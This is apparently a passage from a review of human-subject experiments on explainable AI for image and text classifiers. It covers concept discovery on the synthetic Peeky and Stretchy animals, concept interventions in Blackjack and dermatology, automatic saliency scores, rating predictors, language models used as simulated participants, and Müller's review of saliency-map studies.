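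To test whether people learn which features a classifier uses, experimenters have to know those features themselves. So Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Both have a spine of four blocks and legs made of four more. One pair of legs is tucked inwards on a Peeky and extended outwards on a Stretchy. In a narrow middle range, the position of the legs fits both animals equally well, so a classifier needs other features to tell them apart.

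The researchers planted two such clues. When the legs were ambiguous, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so colour helped to tell them apart. Block shape was less useful. When the legs were clear, Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, but when the legs were ambiguous, either animal could have either shape. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

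A network trained on these pictures classified 96.7% of new ones correctly. Sixt and colleagues tested what it had learned by changing one attribute at a time and recording the effect on its output. The last column of the table shows the fraction of the change in the logit, from 0 to 1, that a linear relationship with the attribute could explain.

| Attribute changed | Label flipped | Change in logit accounted for |
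|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Changing the background or posture sometimes flipped the label, but in no consistent direction. The correct answers for participants were therefore that the legs, colour and shape were relevant to the network and the background and posture were not.

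Participants saw one of three displays, each with 50 images. The simplest arranged ordinary pictures in five columns by the network's output, from "very certain" that the animal was a Peeky, through "unsure", to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy. Anyone with access to a classifier can make this display, since it requires only images and the classifier's outputs.

The next display used counterfactual images, which alter a picture to change the network's answer. The network was invertible, meaning that the researchers could turn its internal description of an image back into a picture. If $z = \varphi(x)$ is the description of image $x$, the network's logit is

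$$f(x) = w^{\mathsf T}z + b.$$

Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the weights $w$ to the description and converting the result back gives a new picture, $\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$, with the logit

$$f(\tilde{x}) = w^{\mathsf T}(z + \alpha w) + b = f(x) + \alpha\, w^{\mathsf T}w.$$

Suppose positive logits mean Stretchy, a Peeky has a logit of −1, and $w^{\mathsf T}w = 4$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new picture has a logit of +1, so the network labels it a Stretchy. Each row of the display showed one animal changing step by step in this way.

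The last display used concepts that an algorithm found by factorizing the network's activations, much as CRAFT does. Each row had five example images with the concept's region highlighted. The researchers kept the five of ten concepts that correlated most with the logit.

### A plain grid did better than discovered concepts

Sixt and colleagues first gave 50 people the grid alone, to check the task was hard enough for a better explanation to help. Of the 43 whose answers they kept, 86% recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that the colour did.

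For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees. Everyone watched three tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network and wrote a reason for each answer. Correct answers earned a bonus. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 71 with the grid, 62 with counterfactuals and 59 with concepts. The table shows the share of correct answers.

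| Attribute | Grid | Counterfactual images | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Guessing would give a score of 50%, and answering "relevant" every time would give 60%. People shown discovered concepts scored below 50% on every attribute. They also did worse than people shown the grid, and the difference was highly significant. Exclusions probably did not cause this difference, since the researchers removed more people for poor answers from the concept group (21 of 80) than from the grid group (9 of 80).

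Counterfactual images were not significantly better than the grid overall, but they made the effects of the legs and the colour easier to notice, because people could see an animal gradually turn red while everything else stayed roughly the same. With the grid, people had to notice a tendency among many different animals. Some reasoned that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds, and most of them missed the colour bias.

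The counterfactuals also misled some people about the background, which changed slightly as a side effect of the image generation. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes along each row on a scale from 0 to 1. The background shifted by 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 people who wrote that they had noticed the background changing, 12 concluded that it was relevant.

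### Why highlighted regions failed here

Colour, block shape and posture are all properties of the animal's body, so a viewer can't tell which of them matters from an explanation that highlights the body. The examples should all share the relevant property, but if five highlighted animals are both blue and cubic, either property could be the concept. The viewer may also dismiss colour altogether if it varies slightly between the animals.

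The position of the legs is also difficult to highlight, because it is a relationship between the legs and the spine rather than a feature in one place. One participant expected only the legs and the ends of the spine to be highlighted, but complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Across all groups, 38 people wrote that they expected relevant features to be highlighted completely and consistently. Sixt and colleagues describe this as a common difficulty with concepts.

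The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's logit (0.21 to 0.34), so even the best of them could account for only about 12% of its variation ($0.34^2 \approx 0.12$). A display of such concepts would be hard to learn from even if people understood every one.

This still doesn't fully explain why people scored so far below chance. Confusion alone should have produced scores near 50%, so the concepts must have pushed people towards particular wrong answers. The written comments don't show clearly how this happened. In the published figures, 81% of the concept group called the background relevant, but one participant in that group wrote that the reason could be colour, shape or rotation, because some rows highlighted the animal and not the background.

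Sixt and colleagues designed the animals to be difficult for existing methods, and they tested one concept-discovery method on one network. The original method uses non-negative factorization, as CRAFT does, but their network's activations included negative values, so they had to use a factorization without that constraint. The resulting concepts can cancel each other out, which may make them harder to interpret, and non-negative concepts might have worked better.

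The researchers argue that a method that performs poorly on their animals would probably also perform poorly on natural photographs with overlapping features. This is plausible for faces, for example, where signs of age, sex and ethnicity occupy the same pixels. The argument is less relevant to a hospital tag or a snowy background, because a highlighted region can separate these from the object. The results also don't apply directly to named concepts. Someone who suspected that colour mattered could collect blue and red animals and compute a concept activation vector for colour. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment, concept scores did lead people to reject a faulty network, but only after they were warned about the cue.

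Finding the bias may not change what people do. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues noticed that participants considered a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Concepts shown with their locations

CRAFT combines discovered concepts with heatmaps that show where each one occurs in an image. A viewer who sees a highlighted patch of snow beside other crops of snow learns both where the concept is and what the network detected there. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on Colin and colleagues' husky, leaf and fox tasks and report that it significantly improved people's performance in two of the three.

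This is the strongest evidence so far that people can learn something about a classifier from discovered concepts. Participants had to predict the network's answers, so recognising the concepts was not enough. The result probably differs from that of Sixt and colleagues partly because of the cue. In the husky task, the network relied on the background, which doesn't overlap with the animal and is recognisable to everyone from a small crop.

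The choice of method also matters. ACE, which also finds its concepts in pieces of images, barely helped people in Geng and colleagues' husky-and-wolf task. In Elisha and colleagues' matching test, people chose the right ACE concept 58.5% of the time. The two experiments used different images and participants, but they suggest that people can recognise many of a method's concepts without predicting the classifier any better.

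Named concepts have had less testing of this kind. Even in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, participants never saw the concept scores.

### Letting people correct the concepts

Koh and colleagues found that correcting the concepts in a concept bottleneck model made its labels much more accurate, but they simulated the corrections. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) let people make the corrections (*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, xAI 2025 conference).

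In the larger of their two experiments, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. After one game without help, they received recommended moves from a model that looked at pictures of the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. In testing, one version of the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time, and a deliberately weaker version 81.3%. For each version, some participants saw only the recommended move, some also saw the concepts, and some could change the concepts with sliders. A fourth group had saliency maps as well as sliders.

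| Display | Best move chosen, accurate model | Best move chosen, weaker model | Agreement with accurate model | Agreement with weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 73.9% |

Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more often (p = 0.036) and choose the best move more often (p = 0.042). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would roughly double them, putting both above the 5% threshold. The one-tailed test found a small improvement in accuracy from the concepts alone, although Furby and colleagues conclude in their summary that greater agreement did not lead to a significant rise in accuracy. Their conclusion is true of the sliders.

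In games where people used the sliders, their move matched the model's original recommendation 76.7% of the time, almost the same as the 77.1% in other games. The rate with sliders rises to 86.7% if a match with any recommendation the model made, before or after a change, counts as agreement. But a player who had already decided to take another card could move the sliders until the model recommended it, and this would count too. People who used the sliders did not choose significantly better moves.

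In the other experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All saw a model's diagnosis and its clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change the concepts. Half of the displays also included saliency maps. Doctors were right 81.7% of the time with the maps and 75.0% without them, but with so few people this difference was not significant. Nobody worked without concepts, so the experiment can't show whether concepts helped.

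On photographs where the doctors moved a slider, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the others. The model was right on 70% of the photographs, and Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped doctors trust it to the right degree. But doctors may simply have reached for the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. Agreeing at the right rate is also not the same as agreeing in the right cases. A doctor who accepted a random 70% of the diagnoses and reversed the rest would be right only

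$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of the time. In fact, doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time.

People's corrections also improved the models' labels less than the simulated corrections had. Their changes often made the concepts more accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's label, except with the weaker Blackjack model. In the skin experiment, only 14 of 93 changes altered the diagnosis. People often moved sliders to see what would happen rather than to correct a concept. They also usually changed only two or three concepts per image, and these were not necessarily the ones the model weighted most, so a doctor could correct a concept that seemed important without changing the diagnosis.

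## Can automatic scores or simulated users replace human participants?

Researchers who develop explanation methods often want to compare many versions on thousands of images, which is hard to do with human participants. Most instead use scores that a program computes from the explanations. More recently, some have trained programs to predict how people would rate an explanation, or asked a language model to answer as a participant would. The automatic scores mostly have not led to the same conclusions as experiments with people. The evidence for the newer substitutes comes mainly from people's opinions of explanations, and some of these substitutes have not been compared with people at all.

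### What the automatic scores measure

The pointing game and intersection-over-union compare a saliency map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its strongest point lies inside the box. If this happens in 120 of 150 images, the attribution method scores

$$\frac{120}{150} = 0.80.$$

For intersection-over-union, a program first keeps only the part of the map above some threshold. It then divides the area that this region shares with the box by the total area that the two cover. If the region has 300 pixels, the box has 500 and they share 200, the score is

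$$\frac{200}{300 + 500 - 200} \approx 0.33.$$

The deletion score measures faithfulness instead. A program blackens the pixels of the image, starting with those the map marks most strongly, and records the network's probability for the class as it goes. The score is roughly the average of these probabilities. If the probability is 0.9 at the start and 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 after each further quarter of the pixels, the score is

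$$\frac{0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.30.$$

Lower is better, because a steep fall suggests that the map found the pixels the network needed.

Scores based on boxes reward a map for marking the object, whether or not the network used the object. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, a map that correctly marks the snow gets a low score. The deletion score avoids this problem, but a half-blackened photograph looks unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall for that reason alone. Colin and colleagues also point out that the score favours attribution methods that remove parts of the image in the same way when they compute their maps.

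### Scores compared with human performance

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether scores based on bounding boxes predict how accurately people accept or reject a network's labels. They used the 150 unaltered photographs in each of two collections, ImageNet and dogs, that the network had labelled correctly. For Grad-CAM maps of ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with intersection-over-union, 0.21 with the pointing game, and 0.15 with a score that counts a map as correct if its intersection-over-union is above 0.5. For Grad-CAM maps of dogs, and for extremal perturbation maps of both collections, all the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

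Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy ($0.22^2 \approx 0.05$). People often made the right decision when the map hardly overlapped with the object. However, as few as two people saw each image with each kind of map, so the accuracy estimate for each image was very imprecise, which would weaken any correlation. The network also classified all of these images correctly, so the result doesn't show whether the scores predict how well people catch its errors.

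In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues found near-zero correlations between three box-based scores for Grad-CAM maps and people's confidence in the prediction. The scores also had no meaningful relationship with people's choices among four predictions. When participants were told the true class of an ImageNet photograph, their accuracy fell slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who knew the class may have preferred maps that covered the object well, which was not a good guide to the right answer.

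Colin and colleagues compared attribution methods' deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, with how useful the methods were to people in their husky, leaf and fox tasks. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. In the two tasks where maps helped people, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. Six methods per task are too few to establish that more faithful maps are less useful, but a developer who picked a method by its deletion score would have chosen badly.

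An explanation can be faithful without being useful, because people also have to understand it. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete list of the network's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help anyone predict the network's output.

Two other automatic measures looked more promising. Colin and colleagues estimated how complicated each map was from how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in one of the two tasks where maps helped, but the result for the other, the leaves task, was inconclusive. The second measure was a program that estimates how similar two image patches look to people. It was the basis for their finding that maps help less when the marked regions look alike in the two classes. For the foxes, this similarity was high with every method. Developers might be able to use such a measure to predict when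 no saliency map is likely to help with a particular task, but the relationship rests on only three tasks and needs testing on others.

### Ratings, abilities and automatic scores in one experiment

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation on what people thought of them, what people could do with them, and how they scored on automatic measures. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that works back from the output to the pixels, letting only positive influences through. Its maps look like line drawings of the object's edges.

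The main analyses covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps. Each person saw only one kind of map and completed 12 trials, each on a different ImageNet class. In each trial, participants studied three photographs of the class with their maps, estimated what percentage of the class's images a ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and predicted whether the classifier would label each of six more photographs correctly. At the end, they rated their trust in the maps and the classifier and their satisfaction with the explanations.

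The researchers also computed seven automatic scores. Besides deletion, these were:

- insertion, which adds the most strongly marked pixels to a blurred image first and measures how the probability rises;
- monotonicity, which measures how well the map's values agree with the probabilities as pixels are added;
- sparseness and entropy, which measure how concentrated the map is;
- sensitivity, which measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly;
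- the energy pointing game, which measures the share of the map's total weight that lies inside the box.

The arrows in the table show whether higher or lower values are better, according to Kares and colleagues.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 ↑ | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, from 1 to 5 ↑ | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, in points ↓ | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
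| Wrong predictions for single images ↓ | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion ↓ | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion ↑ | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity ↑ | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness ↓ | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy ↓ | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sensitivity ↓ | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy pointing game ↑ | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The three kinds of evaluation would lead a developer to different conclusions. People's ratings of the maps did not differ significantly. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores. But people estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and they also made better predictions about single images with Grad-CAM than with LIME.

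Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and its users were wrong about 37% of the single images, compared with 50% for guessing. No participants worked without maps, so the experiment can't show whether Grad-CAM helped. The layout may also have favoured Grad-CAM, because its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation didn't show it at all. The original photograph appeared above every map, but users of LIME and Guided Backpropagation had to combine the two pictures in their heads.

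### Do better scores go with better estimates?

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people with the same kind of map made better estimates in trials where the maps scored better. Of the 21 tests, one for each combination of score and kind of map, 12 were significant. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in the other seven.

Only deletion and the energy pointing game had significant results solely in the expected direction, and neither score was significant for all three kinds of map. With Guided Backpropagation, estimates were about 4.3 points closer to the truth when the deletion score was 0.1 lower.

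Kares and colleagues may have read the sparseness score backwards, which would explain some of the odd results. Sparseness and entropy are both meant to measure how concise a map is, and they treat low values of both as concise. But the two scores rank the three kinds of map in opposite orders, and Guided Backpropagation's thin lines get the highest sparseness value while Grad-CAM's broad patches get the lowest. This suggests that a high sparseness value means a more concise map. If so, Guided Backpropagation was best on five of the seven scores, and two of the seven unexpected associations were in the expected direction.

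The significance tests are also less convincing than they look. Every participant with a given kind of map saw the same 12 trials, so each score had only 12 different values. The analysis allowed for differences between people but not for differences between classes. If the network's accuracy was easy to guess for one or two classes, any score that was unusual for those classes would seem to predict people's performance.

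Kares and colleagues call automatic scores and tests of people's abilities complementary. Scores such as deletion measure whether a map reflects the network, while tests with people measure whether anyone can use the map. They recommend Grad-CAM when people's understanding is the priority. They suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, although some studies found Grad-CAM more faithful. But an auditor has to read the map, so a faithful map that people misread would be of little use. It would make more sense to use faithfulness scores to rule out maps that misrepresent the network, then test the rest with people.

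### Why ratings cannot stand in for performance

Asking people for their opinion is easier than testing their performance, but the two can give opposite results. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate and was right 75% of the time.

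The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates the AI had identified as similar, much like a nearest-neighbour explanation. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, much like a concept explanation. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, people judged the fat content themselves, with advice from the AI, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

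| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Judging the food: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the food preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and found them more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower with the lists than with the similar plates. A designer who relied on their ratings would therefore have chosen the explanation that led to more over-reliance. The other experiment would not have revealed this problem, because people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations.

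Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They suggest that people had to study the explanations to predict the AI's decisions, whereas people judging the food could simply accept its advice. Ingredient lists seemed to take more effort to check, and people may also have thought an AI that named ingredients was more competent.

The way researchers observe people can also change the outcome. In a third study, 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar plates. This matches the preference of people who predicted the AI's decisions, perhaps because talking made participants think harder about the explanations.

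The experiment also shows that explanations can help. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. Still, someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

People's ratings of their own understanding are similarly unreliable. In *HIVE*, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task. The average fell to 3.5 when they learned their task scores, and several said they had done worse than they expected.

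### Programs that predict people's opinions

In a 2026 conference paper, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues introduced PASTA, a program that predicts how people would rate an explanation of an image classifier. To train it, they collected about 633,000 ratings from 24 people, covering 20 explanation methods, including saliency maps and concept bottleneck models, on images from four collections. Its predictions therefore reflect the preferences of a small group.

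The raters answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. They generally preferred saliency maps to concept explanations. To predict a rating, PASTA feeds the picture with its heatmap, or a sentence listing the concepts, into a model trained on images and text. A small network then turns the result into a score. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested PASTA on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. PASTA reproduced the answers to the first two questions best, partly because the raters agreed more with each other on these.

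The first question creates a risk when developers use the score to choose explanations. A map that exposes a wolf classifier's reliance on snow would probably get a low rating, because a person would not explain "wolf" that way. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose combining PASTA with faithfulness scores, which would partly guard against this. But in one application, they choose the explanation with the highest predicted rating on this question for each image. If only some of the explanations reveal a fault in the network, this procedure could hide it.

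*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses existing models as judges instead of training a new one. People first compared explanations from three concept bottleneck models on 300 images of birds, everyday objects and scenes. They saw two predictions at a time, each with up to five concepts, and chose the better explanation or declared a tie. Three people judged each of the 900 pairs.

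Five models that accept both images and text then rated each explanation from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds up the ratings and rescales the total to a score from 0 to 1:

$$q = \frac{(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5) - 5}{40}.$$

Ratings of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7, for example, add up to 33 and give a score of 0.70.

When most of the three people judging a pair of explanations preferred the same one, the panel of five models agreed with the majority 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 83% when all three people agreed. With ties included, the panel matched the majority judgement 56.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Combining the models helped, since the best single model reached 63.3% on the pairs with a clear preference. These figures may be slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues used the same human judgements to choose between several rating scales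 and ways of combining the models.

The panel had an unclear target to aim for. All three people agreed on 31.4% of the pairs, exactly two agreed on 56.4%, and on the rest all three gave different answers. Two randomly chosen people who judged the same pair would therefore agree only about half the time:

$$0.314 + \frac{0.564}{3} \approx 0.50.$$

PASTA and *CBX-Bench* both work with images, and their scores have been shown to match, to some extent, which explanations people like. Neither comparison shows that high-scoring explanations help people understand the classifier better. In the food experiment, people preferred the ingredient lists, so a program that perfectly predicted their preferences would have recommended those lists.

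### Language models as participants

A simulated participant takes the test instead of predicting opinions. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to test concept explanations of text classifiers. The language model reads a task description, then some texts with the classifier's labels and concept explanations. It then predicts the classifier's labels for new texts that come without explanations. Colin and colleagues used the same design with people and images.

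The researchers tested five ways of finding concepts on biographies, film reviews and tweets, mostly with the language model GPT-4o-mini as the simulated participant. Non-negative matrix factorization, which CRAFT also uses, ranked first, and two methods ranked below providing no explanations. Two other language models produced similar rankings. Methods with better faithfulness scores tended to do better with the simulated participants, unlike in Colin and colleagues' experiments with people.

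However, agreement among language models is not evidence that people would agree with them. *ConSim* had no human participants. It cites earlier work in which language models gave similar results to people, but acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking. Language models may also use information that people miss. A model can easily read a long list of concepts, whereas participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment overlooked more concepts as the lists grew.

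In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a critical follow-up, also on text. They broadly reproduced the earlier ranking and found that simulated participants can largely bypass the explanations. In one condition, the language model was given only the task description and the class names, with no information about how the classifier behaved, yet it predicted more than 70% of the labels correctly on several collections of texts.

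The test contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.70.$$

The same texts were probably hard for both the simulator and the classifier. Balancing the test items is therefore not enough to rule out this shortcut, although it works well when people assume that the classifier is right.

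Explanations changed the simulators' answers only a little. One task was to distinguish biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. For the class "dentist", one method found a concept with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another found one with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against the class. The simulator's average score was 71.2% with both methods, although the first concept seems much more informative. On film reviews, the simulator's answers matched the true label almost every time, whatever explanations it had seen.

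Three of the four language models tested as simulators did slightly better with explanations than without, while the fourth did worse. The gains were clearest for texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could not simply solve the task itself. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores. Hiding the class names prevents the simulator from solving the task itself but leads to label leakage.

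Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks, including more of the classifier's errors and comparing several simulators. They tested language models with up to 15 billion parameters and without extended reasoning, so larger models may behave differently. A more capable model might follow the explanations better, but it might also do better without them. Researchers could test whether such a model can replace people by giving it the tasks from an existing human experiment. On Colin and colleagues' images, for example, Grad-CAM should help a good substitute with the huskies and wolves but not with the foxes.

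*ConSim* proposes using simulated participants to choose which explanations to test with people. This seems reasonable, since its experiments with GPT-4o-mini covered 24,560 settings and cost about $7. Testing a few promising methods with people can also be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one attribution method on one task, and Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 participants. According to Kim and colleagues, the larger obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design the study and build its interface.

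## What decides whether an explanation helps?

Saliency maps helped people notice that a classifier relied on snow, but did not help them predict which kind of fox a classifier would name or judge whether it had identified a dog's breed correctly. Müller (2024) tried to explain such differences by reviewing 68 user studies, from 52 publications, that measured how saliency maps affected people's performance with images.

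### What the 68 studies found

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation.

| Outcome | Share of the 47 studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 55.3% | 26 |
| Some result with no effect | 70.2% | 33 |
| Some cost | 29.8% | 14 |

The numbers add up to 73, although there were only 47 studies, because Müller counted a study under every outcome it reported. If maps helped people on images the network got wrong but hurt them on images it got right, the study counts as both a benefit and a harm. At least 13 studies must therefore appear in more than one row.

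The percentages are not success rates, and they don't measure the size of the effects. A tiny gain in one condition counts as much as a large gain in all of them, and "no effect" can include studies that were too small to detect one. Some of the 47 studies may have compared maps only with chance, since the review elsewhere reports only 38 studies with a no-explanation condition.

Müller set no minimum quality standard and says most of the studies raise methodological concerns. Only 52.9% reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, including those that stated only whether a difference was significant, and 16.2% gave no information about their participants.

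In about half of the publications, the user study was an add-on to test a new technique. Researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of their own method, which probably affects comparisons between saliency maps and other explanations. Ordinary maps did worse than extended maps or other kinds of explanation in 19 of 25 studies.

A meta-analysis could give more weight to larger and better studies, but Müller leaves that for future work. Other reviews haven't settled whether explanations help. According to Müller, a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people without AI, but no better than people given AI advice alone. That review included only two or three studies of image classification. The 2026 review of explanations in medical decisions also found mixed results.

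### The task and the network's errors

The main pattern in Müller's review is that saliency maps helped more often when people judged the network than when they judged the image. Judging the network included tasks such as predicting its answer or looking for a bias, while judging the image included tasks such as naming the bird or the disease.

| What people judge | Network right | Network wrong |
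|---|---|---|
| The network | Maps rarely help and sometimes hurt | Maps often help |
| The image | Maps sometimes help | Maps rarely help and sometimes hurt |

A strange map can be a sign that the network is about to make a mistake, which helps people predict its answer. To identify a bird themselves, people need to look at the right part of it, and a map is more likely to mark that part when the network has identified the bird correctly.

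However, the evidence for the second row is thin. Müller bases that row on the experiment in which ophthalmologists graded retinas and on four publications about learning to tell similar classes apart. In two of the four, people actually predicted a network's answers, and in the other two, they took the final test without a network. Still, the heatmaps in Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's experiment also helped people only with everyday objects that the network had labelled correctly.

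Sorting studies by task can also be somewhat arbitrary. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked people whether a label was right, and so did *HIVE* in one of its tasks. Müller classifies the first study as judging the image and the *HIVE* task as judging the network, but acknowledges that the distinction is slight.

Müller concludes that a saliency map helps when the person's difficulty is not knowing where to look. This would explain why the evidence of benefits is most consistent for finding biases, since a map that highlights the background can be enough to reveal one.

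If this is right, misplaced highlights should do harm mainly when location matters. The evidence so far fits. In the age experiment, where people already knew where to look, random maps were about as good as real ones. But in a visual quality control experiment that Müller describes, people had to find something in the image, and misplaced highlights made them less accurate than no highlights at all. In a study of chess players choosing their moves, one kind of map helped a lot, while two others, which highlighted too few or too many positions, made the players do worse.

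These comparisons are between very different experiments, and Müller had to infer from each publication what participants needed to know. A proper test would use pairs of tasks that differ only in whether location is enough to find the answer.

### Where the network looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues suspected that saliency maps didn't help in the task with red foxes and kit foxes because the maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not which features it detects there. They also considered whether the maps were unfaithful or too complex, but the fox maps were about as faithful and as simple as the maps that helped in their other tasks.

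To test their idea, they cut out the patches that each attribution method marked as most important in the two classes. They used a program called LPIPS to estimate how different the two classes' patches would look to a person. Subtracting this estimate from 1 gives a similarity score. The table shows the range of similarity scores across the six methods, next to their Utility scores. A Utility score of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

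| Task | Similarity of marked patches | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.24 to 0.31 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves | 0.28 to 0.44 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.38 to 0.41 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Across all 18 combinations of method and task, the correlation between the published similarity and Utility scores is about −0.75. Within single tasks, it is −0.97 for the huskies and wolves, −0.62 for the leaves and −0.31 for the foxes, though each is based on only six methods.

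Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. But in their own results, Integrated Gradients helped people significantly on the leaves, where its similarity was 0.411, slightly higher than any method's on the foxes. If there is a threshold, it must differ between tasks.

The correlation also doesn't show that similarity caused the failure, because the three tasks used different networks and different kinds of mistake, and people knew more about some of the classes than others. The fox network's errors may follow no rule a person could learn, in which case adding information about what the network detected wouldn't help either.

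A more direct test is to add the missing information about what the network detects. Müller lists six publications that combined maps with some form of concept explanation and reports that the combination helped more than ordinary maps in all of them. One of the six, Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, doesn't belong on the list because its participants never saw the concept scores. CRAFT also adds this information, but it helped people in no more of Colin and colleagues' tasks than saliency maps had, so the missing information is probably only part of the problem.

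### People expect the network to see what they see

People also bring assumptions to an explanation, mainly that the network will classify an image as they would. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection.

If people project their own beliefs onto the network, they should be most confident that it is right when they find the image easy. To test this in their 2021 experiment, the researchers asked seven raters which pairs of categories they could tell apart. With familiar categories, participants were better at predicting the network's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. Maps weakened both effects. People may simply assume that the network is usually right, which would produce much the same result because they can only choose the true label if they know the category. Either way, people start with an expectation that maps have to correct.

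In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of maps and example images. They asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, which of two labels a ResNet-50 had given to each of 89 photographs. About a third of the photographs were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but a network confidently gets wrong. The percentages below, calculated from the published statistical model, estimate how often a typical participant would correctly predict the network's label for a typical image.

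| What people saw | Network right | Ordinary errors | Errors on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
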